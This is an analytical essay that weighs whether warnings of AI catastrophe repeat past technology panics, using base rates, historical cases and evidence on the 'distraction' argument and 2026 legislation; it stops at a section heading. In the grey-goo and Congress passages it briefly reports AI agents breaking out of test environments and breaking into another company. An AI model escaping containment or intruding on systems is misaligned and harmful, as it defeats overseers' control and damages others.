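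Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, lists social media as the latest in a series of panics that includes those over cheap crime fiction, pinball machines, comics and video nasties. Critics have raised similar fears, again warning of addiction, and the American psychologist Jean Twenge has argued that smartphones and social media are causing depression among teenagers. In Britain, the health secretary Matt Hancock called for limits on teenagers' screen time in 2018 and promised to stand up to the companies. Orben notes that this brought him good publicity but achieved relatively little.

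Walsh also points out that social media, unlike the objects of earlier panics, are a place where people spread the alarm. He thinks that on balance the platforms make panics more likely, though some scholars had hoped that giving more people a public voice would calm such scares, because the accused could answer back.

Orben's own research is one of the main reasons to doubt the alarm. Before her 2020 article, she had found that technology use had only a tiny association with teenagers' well-being. Future quotes *Scientific American*'s summary, in which technology moved well-being by less than half a percent. Eating potatoes had nearly the same association, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

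The finding is good evidence against the claim that screens are ruining a whole generation, but it is little help to a parent whose child has become ill, because the average can be small even if a few children are badly harmed. Orben herself criticises studies that assume all children react alike, and wants researchers to examine particular uses and groups. The potato comparison also covers technology use in general, so it can't rule out harm from one feature of one platform.

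Orben is a participant in this dispute as well as its historian. Her theory implies that claims like Twenge's belong to a familiar and wasteful cycle, and her own results point the same way. She may be right about both the cycle and social media, but nobody should treat social media as another confirmed panic and then use it as evidence for the theory, since she and Twenge disagree about whether the alarm is out of proportion.

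## What past alarms can and cannot show about AI

People who dismiss the alarm about AI as another panic usually rely on a base rate, which is how often something turned out to be true in similar cases. Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. Most past alarms about new technologies were false.
2. The alarm about AI resembles them.
3. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably false.

Past cases can help predict a new one if someone has counted them all and knows the new one is of the same kind. A doctor who has seen a hundred children with a certain rash, and watched 95 of them recover untreated, can expect the next child with that rash to recover too. Nobody has counted alarms about technology so carefully, and people disagree about which of them AI resembles.

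### Which alarms people remember

Pessimists Archive, Marc Andreessen's source for past panics, has no reason to include early warnings about tobacco, which proved right. People also remember alarms selectively. Once everyone accepts a warning, it becomes routine safety advice and people forget that it was ever controversial, but they still laugh at a foolish prediction about electric light. A list of foolish alarms can therefore show that some alarms were foolish, but not that most were.

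Scott Alexander made this point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in reply to someone who had argued that AI would be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee. If someone looking for reasons why Russia will win its war in Ukraine reports that it has good tanks, that is almost no evidence that it will win, because any army is good at something. Coffee was also a poor example, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

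Alexander admits that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story is a good warning against overconfidence, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is possible.

Alarms about human extinction are a special case because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Any list of past extinction alarms would therefore consist entirely of false alarms, however dangerous the past had been.

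### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that prevented engine knock, would be a "serious menace to the public health". General Motors replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that it had no experimental data, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Within three years the additive had killed about a dozen of the workers who made it.

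At a government conference in May 1925, a health official who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer argued that 27 months of public use of leaded petrol would have revealed any danger. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, about half a century after Clark's warning. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

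Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the jagged dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers. A British study published in 1930 found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of employees who had worked with the material for 20 years or more. Parliament introduced dust controls the next year, but the authorities prosecuted only two offenders before 1969. Britain banned all asbestos in 1998–99, a century after Deane's report. By then researchers expected it to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years.

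The asbestos dispute isn't quite over in the United States. In 2024 the government restricted the last type still in use, and industry groups challenged the rule as too strict while unions challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed both sets of challenges for lack of standing in November 2026, according to *National Law Review* (*Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*).

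Part of the delay arose because the diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. As factories became less dusty, their owners could say that the sick had inhaled the dust of earlier years and that current conditions were safe, and nobody could prove otherwise for decades. A few years of chatbots without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence about a danger that people expect from later, stronger systems.

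In another respect, though, lead and asbestos are more like AI's present harms than the feared catastrophe. Deane had seen injured workers, and doctors had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. Someone who warns about superintelligence has to argue from what current systems do to what a different kind of system might do.

### A count of alleged false alarms

Lead and asbestos are no fairer a sample than Andreessen's panics, since they are famous for having been real dangers. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) had the same problem, because every case in it was a danger that governments had underestimated. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collects 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly from four works critical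 of health and environmental scares, and compares each with the scientific evidence.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Governments had not regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
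| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms by the study's definition. Three of these were a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, American limits on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

The definition counts an alarm as false only if a government acted on it and later science showed, with high confidence, that the danger did not exist. A critic writing for Cambridge Network reasonably objected to this. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was clearly a false alarm, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Proving something harmless is also very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

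The panic view does better if every unregulated alarm and every unsettled one is counted as false. There are then 47 false alarms and 28 real ones, leaving out the two categories that fit neither description. That majority depends on every doubtful case being false, in a sample taken largely from people who thought the alarms were foolish. Most of the sample concerns chemicals, medicines, food and pollution, so it provides little evidence about new media.

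The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and earlier new strains had always led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

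Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what officials knew at the time. A person who gives a disaster a 10% chance, as Geoffrey Hinton does with AI, expects it not to happen nine times out of ten, so its absence wouldn't show that the estimate was bad. The response to a risk can be judged separately from the estimate. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the epidemic appeared, which would have avoided the deaths. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow development, but not for a pause, proposed something similar.

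### Alarms that people acted on

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and the disaster did not happen. Critics were still describing the danger as exaggerated in 1994, but Hansen and Tickner class it as real.

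The millennium bug is harder to judge. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, and few serious failures followed. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency considered the bug a possible false alarm for future study, but it isn't among the 88 cases.

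One way to tell an averted danger from a false alarm is to check whether the harm had begun before anyone acted, as it had with ozone. Another is to check whether the harm shrinks along with its supposed cause. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that from 1976 American blood-lead levels fell closely in step with the use of leaded petrol, strong evidence that lead from petrol had been getting into people's blood. A third is to compare those who took precautions with those who didn't.

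Programmers who set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems found failures, so the millennium bug was a real defect. How much damage it would have done without repairs is less clear. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy prepared late and still had little trouble. Defenders of the repair effort reply that those countries benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Both may be right, in which case the repairs prevented real failures but some of the spending was unnecessary.

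If no AI catastrophe happens, that won't settle the argument, but smaller incidents might help. If companies that isolate their test systems from the internet have fewer break-ins than companies that don't, the precautions are probably working against a real danger. If neither group has break-ins, the sceptics' case gets stronger.

### What AI resembles

People who feared novels, comics and television mostly worried about how the content affected young minds, and they seldom worked on the medium themselves. Some worries about chatbots fit that description. Robert Williams's arrest doesn't, because nobody disputes that it happened. The fear of losing control of AI doesn't fit well either, because some of the people who express it built the technology. Lead and asbestos manufacturers, by contrast, denied the danger of their products.

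Recombinant DNA is a better match. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do.

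They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. They required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as evidence grew that the hybrids were much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared. No known epidemic has come from the research.

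A sceptic can count Asilomar as a false alarm, and a supporter of precaution can answer that a short delay, which did little harm, gave scientists time to find that out. That answer supports delaying AI only if the delay would also be short and do little harm, which is doubtful. Much of the biologists' work depended on public grants, so the agency that funded it could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies compete using private money. The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and campaigners complained of similar omissions at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

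### Grey goo

Nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules, is the closest parallel to the present dispute because it also had a catastrophe scenario that competed with concern about an ordinary hazard. The journalist Roger Highfield traces the scenario to *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by Eric Drexler, an enthusiast for the technology. Drexler imagined tiny machines that copied themselves until they consumed everything around them and left only "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the idea in *Wired* magazine in 2000. In 2003, remarks by the Prince of Wales led to what *Physics World* called banner headlines about impending doom.

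The ordinary worry about nanotechnology was that particles small enough to enter the body might be toxic. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate the technology, and they held a workshop for specialists. Many participants thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some wanted more research on nanotubes and other particles, which they thought might be hazardous in unpredictable ways.

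The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), reached much the same view. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for regulation to control people's exposure to them. According to the campaign group Corporate Watch (2004), the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had already said that nanotechnology raised no particular issues for society. The group thought the report vindicated the people who had raised concerns.

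Drexler himself argued in 2004 that manufacturers would not need free-roaming replicators and were unlikely to make one by accident. Nobody has built one since. The concern about particles proved better founded. Asbestos had given researchers a reason to look for harm, since Gee and Greenberg had warned in 2001 that any fibre as long, thin and durable would probably cause cancer too. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

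This episode supports people who put present harms first, because the ordinary hazard turned out to be real and the spectacular one did not. But the specialists rejected grey goo because they asked how such a machine would work and concluded that it probably couldn't, not because earlier panics had been false. Experts who ask the same question about AI haven't reached that conclusion, and AI agents have already broken out of test environments, whereas the nanorobots had no comparable working forerunner.

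### The same inference with different cases

Suppose somebody knows nothing about the alarm over AI except that it belongs to some group of past alarms, called a reference class. A formula named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next alarm in the group is real:

chance = (real alarms + 1) ÷ (all alarms + 2)

The added numbers prevent a short run of false alarms from producing an estimate of zero. The table below treats all six media scares (over novels, radio, comics, television, video nasties and video games) as false alarms, along with recombinant DNA and grey goo, which favours the panic view. It includes the atomic bomb because Szilard and other physicists warned the American government about it in 1939, six years before anyone used one.

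| Reference class | Real | Total | Chance that the next is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media scares | 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Recombinant DNA and grey goo | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Recombinant DNA, grey goo and the atomic bomb | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real, false and unregulated alarms, with the unregulated ones counted as false | 28 | 43 | 64% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real and false alarms only | 28 | 32 | 85% |

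The alarm about AI is "probably false" in the top three rows and probably true in the bottom two, although the facts about AI are the same in every row. Adding a single case, the atomic bomb, raises the estimate for warnings by a technology's own developers and promoters from 25% to 40%. Even the media scares, the class most favorable to Andreessen's argument, give a figure more than twice the 5% median in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, because six cases are too few to establish that something is rare. The formula gives an estimate below 5% only after more than 18 false alarms with no real ones.

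These percentages also don't measure the chance of extinction. Hansen and Tickner counted a risk as real if it could harm health or the environment, so the 85% in the bottom row is at most the chance that AI does some serious harm, which it already did in the wrongful arrests in Detroit.

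## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Many people who put present harms first make the distraction argument, that talk of future AI catastrophe takes attention and resources from harms happening now. Joy Buolamwini, for instance, says it diverts both money and legislators' time. Nobody can yet say whether the alarm about catastrophe is justified, but the answer wouldn't settle whether it draws attention from problems such as wrongful arrests.

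### The argument step by step

Critics have mostly made this argument in the press and rarely spell out every step. Swoboda and colleagues pieced it together from the *Nature* editorial of June 2023, news reports and a blog post. Their version goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
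2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is doing today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter is one of the argument's main targets, so their reasoning deserves a close look.

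Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does, because it impressed investors and worried researchers at the same time. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the surge, but the warnings may have contributed too. A critic could also reply that investors in AI companies are mostly paying for data centres and new products, and that very little of their money will go to audits.

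They answer the objection about executives by saying that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that executives already had plenty of influence. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the dangers. They think warnings of catastrophe strengthen the case for regulating companies now.

The events of September 2026 are stronger evidence for a critic. Within three weeks of calling for a slowdown, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had signed the voluntary accord with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That looks a lot like executives dominating a debate and ending up with self-regulation. But members of Congress have since circulated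 several bills that would bind the companies, so the executives haven't settled the matter.

Swoboda and colleagues see little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in early 2024 and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from telling regulators about risks, which suggests that it wanted less discussion of any danger, present or future. The Gemini example is weak evidence, because Pichai was responding to a scandal that people were already discussing and may still have preferred to talk about superintelligence.

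*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) includes a subtler version of the charge, that a company can look responsible by calling for rules on systems that might end humanity while avoiding rules on the lesser systems it already sells. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, since frightened politicians may regulate the lesser systems as well.

They point to California as evidence that politicians were not neglecting present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples are now dated, since Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and California enacted a law on the most advanced models later that year.

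The second premise holds only if attention and money are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one cause gains, another loses. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they are, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless.

A critic can also object to the way Swoboda and colleagues set up the argument. Their version of it lists four effects, but any one of them would be enough if it led to neglect. They also reject several of the effects because nobody has shown that talk of extinction caused them, though nobody has ruled that out. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, civil rights and fairness shared the fourth. Time at a summit is limited,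 so this was a small case of existential risk displacing other subjects. Swoboda and colleagues say that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, as climate summits spend more time on warming than on air pollution. That is only partly convincing, since companies also sell discriminatory software across borders.

A summit's agenda matters less than what happens afterwards. The public might stop worrying about present harms, editors might drop stories about them, funders and staff might move to other work, or legislators might neglect them. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't refute the others. An experiment can test whether readers stop worrying, for example, but only a count of published stories can settle the claim about editors.

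### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran that experiment three times in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned some participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about harms AI is already causing or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or politics between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

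Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Not every study asked all three questions. If the distraction argument is right about public concern, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi raised their p-values because they ran many tests, some of which would look significant by luck.

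| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
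| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, but only one increase was statistically clear. All the changes were small. Participants in the June study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

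The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in May. It is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June study had more participants, and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random, so its finding of no fall deserves more weight. But half of the people in the May study were British and everyone in the June study was American, so the two results can't rule out an effect in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more careful than their title.

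Having people read five headlines once also can't show what months of coverage would do, or whether even the small changes lasted until the next day. More basically, the survey reminded everyone of present harms by asking about them. In ordinary life, a person distracted from biased hiring software never hears about it, and no pollster brings it up. Respondents could also rate every danger highly, whereas someone who writes to a senator has to pick a subject.

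*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, fairly concludes that the experiment is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes makes a similarly limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

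Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument himself, was receptive to the result. When the article came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as public opinion, because campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety had often benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

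### Which messages move people to act

People may worry about something without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their local representative. The study, run in October 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. They therefore had to choose between messages, which the ratings in the Zurich experiment did not require.

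Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people don't reject every warning about a large disaster. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one can matter a lot. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score for mental health.

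The test came from campaigners. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, and hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to laws, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, that also reduce that risk. They therefore had no obvious reason to make warnings of extinction look unpersuasive, but the result does support the strategy they recommend.

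Trippenbach and colleagues also found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even around the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. News of a present harm seems to have raised interest in regulation more than warnings of extinction had.

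This evidence doesn't measure distraction directly, because nobody checked whether reading about extinction made people care less about jobs. It does make distraction of the public less plausible, since a message that few people find compelling is unlikely to displace their other concerns. Politicians and rich donors may respond differently, though, and they can change a budget or an agenda without a mass movement.

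The public mood has also changed since the 2025 test. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Those figures don't separate fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills, but repeating the test might give a different order.

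### Searches, followers and grants

For evidence outside the laboratory, Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on Grunewald's 2023 comparison. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to those who worry about catastrophe than to their critics. He examined whether interest in present harms and support for the people who work on them fell after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

Talk of catastrophe mostly did not draw attention from present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright rose, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Searches for most of the leading critics and their organisations held steady or increased, and Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before.

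These trends are hard to interpret because interest in AI as a whole was rising after ChatGPT, and searches about bias might have risen even more without the talk of extinction. Grunewald tried to account for this with a statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI. In it, a rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a moderate rise in searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and a moderate fall in searches about copyright. Copyright is the only present harm for which the figures give the distraction argument some real support. For most subjects, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He calls the results weak evidence because the model leaves out other things that could influence both kinds of search.

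His figures on funding are more concrete but cover few organisations. The table shows grants from the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, to the Algorithmic Justice League and to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute.

| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000 to $443,000 |
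| DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000 to $550,000 |

In November 2023 ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. This is good evidence that the alarm that spring did not cause an immediate collapse in funding. It is not evidence of much more, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant and may have planned these grants before the alarm began. Grunewald did not measure how fast funding for work on existential risk was growing, or what the ethics organisations would otherwise have received. His data end in 2023, and the Ford grant to DAIR ran for only two years.

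There is even less evidence about staff. An engineer who joins a laboratory to work on controlling superintelligence might otherwise have worked on advertising rather than testing hospital software. To show displacement, somebody would have to ask people who entered AI safety what they had planned to do instead. Grunewald's comparison doesn't include such a survey.

Grunewald came to think that the question of distraction mattered less than the size of the risks. If everyone agreed on how dangerous AI was, now and later, they would have little reason to argue about distraction. That is probably true of researchers, but charities that lose grants would still want to know why.

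### Laws that states and the European Union have passed

Counting laws is one way to measure how much attention each kind of harm receives. American states enacted 144 laws on AI in 2025, and 67 of them, almost half, dealt with deepfakes, according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. California and New York also passed laws that year requiring developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, to prepare and share safety reports.

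Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found much the same balance in the first half of this year. By 1 July states had enacted 109 AI laws. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to enact a full law on frontier models. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028.

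These numbers would look very different if legislators had switched to future dangers. But a count treats every law as equal, and a narrow ban on one kind of fake image may matter less than a law that binds every leading laboratory. It also doesn't show which present harms are getting attention. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, the subject where much AI ethics research began. Colorado, for example, greatly narrowed a law it had passed in 2024. Protection at work has lasted better. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) that states are moving from rules that only make employers disclose their use of AI to rules that require audits and active steps against discrimination.

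Fear of extinction does not explain that collapse well. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but exempted laws on child safety and data centres. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have influenced which subjects states chose to legislate on. Trump calls the catastrophe story a hoax, so in this case present harms seem to have lost ground because a politician wants less regulation of both present and future harms.

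The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both present harms and future catastrophe. It bans some uses, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and sets rules for systems that companies and governments use in hiring, lending, education and policing. These parts deal mainly with present harms. The EU had drafted most of them before ChatGPT appeared, and then, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, "scrambled" to add generative models. The Act kept the earlier rules and added a chapter under which developers of the most powerful models must now assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

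The timing of the EU's rules gives critics a better argument. The duties for powerful models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on hiring, lending and similar uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said that technical standards weren't ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Again, economic growth was the main competitor for attention. CSIS notes that international meetings similarly shifted from safety towards investment and adoption.

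### What Congress took up in 2026

Congress has passed much less than the states. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. That December, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of which covered chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

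The agenda had changed by the following summer. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Then OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. In September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described bills that were mostly about controlling powerful systems. They included the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and let the government halt development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

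Such bills would do little for Robert Williams. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, but only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. If the operator offers the system to others, the requirement would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives these thresholds, which a company selling face recognition to the police would be unlikely to meet. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that only uses AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties.

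This is the best evidence for the distraction argument in any of the four areas, because Congress has limited time and its attention did shift. But lawmakers were partly reacting to what AI systems could already do. The shift began with Mythos's skill at cyberattacks, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which became public in July, added to the pressure. That break-in was a present harm as well as a warning about the future. Bills on familiar harms are also still pending, including one listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) against using AI to impersonate people for fraud. Congress has not passed the major frontier bills either, so nobody can say they took the place of a law on fraud or discrimination.

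Some proposals combine the two concerns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that would require AI companies to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, bargain with unions and give a union representative a seat on the board. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect copyright.

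A draft that led to the FRONTIER Act threatened present protections more directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which would have set safety rules for frontier models and, for three years, overridden state laws on how companies develop AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two California laws the draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires watermarks on AI-generated content. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had asked for both kinds of measure in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. The draft would have left in place state rules on the use of AI, as well as general privacy and civil rights laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also required companies to disclose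 mass layoffs linked to AI.

People who worry about catastrophe were among those who objected. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed overriding the states. In a news story carried by ArcaMax, he said state laws already did far more for child safety and consumer protection. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety but judged it harmful overall for the same reason. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws.

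## Whom journalists quote about AI, and why

Critics say reporters rely too heavily on people from AI companies, who then get to describe both the benefits and the dangers of what they sell. But many technologists privately complain of relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots", Nielsen writes in the overview *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (Nieman Lab, May 2024). Nielsen, who then directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks the research mostly contradicts them. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, most of which had found largely positive coverage with an economic focus.

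Counting sources shows whom reporters quote but not how critical their coverage is, because a reporter can quote a chief executive in order to contradict him. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes research on three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, that found more critical reporting than earlier researchers had assumed.

### British news in 2018

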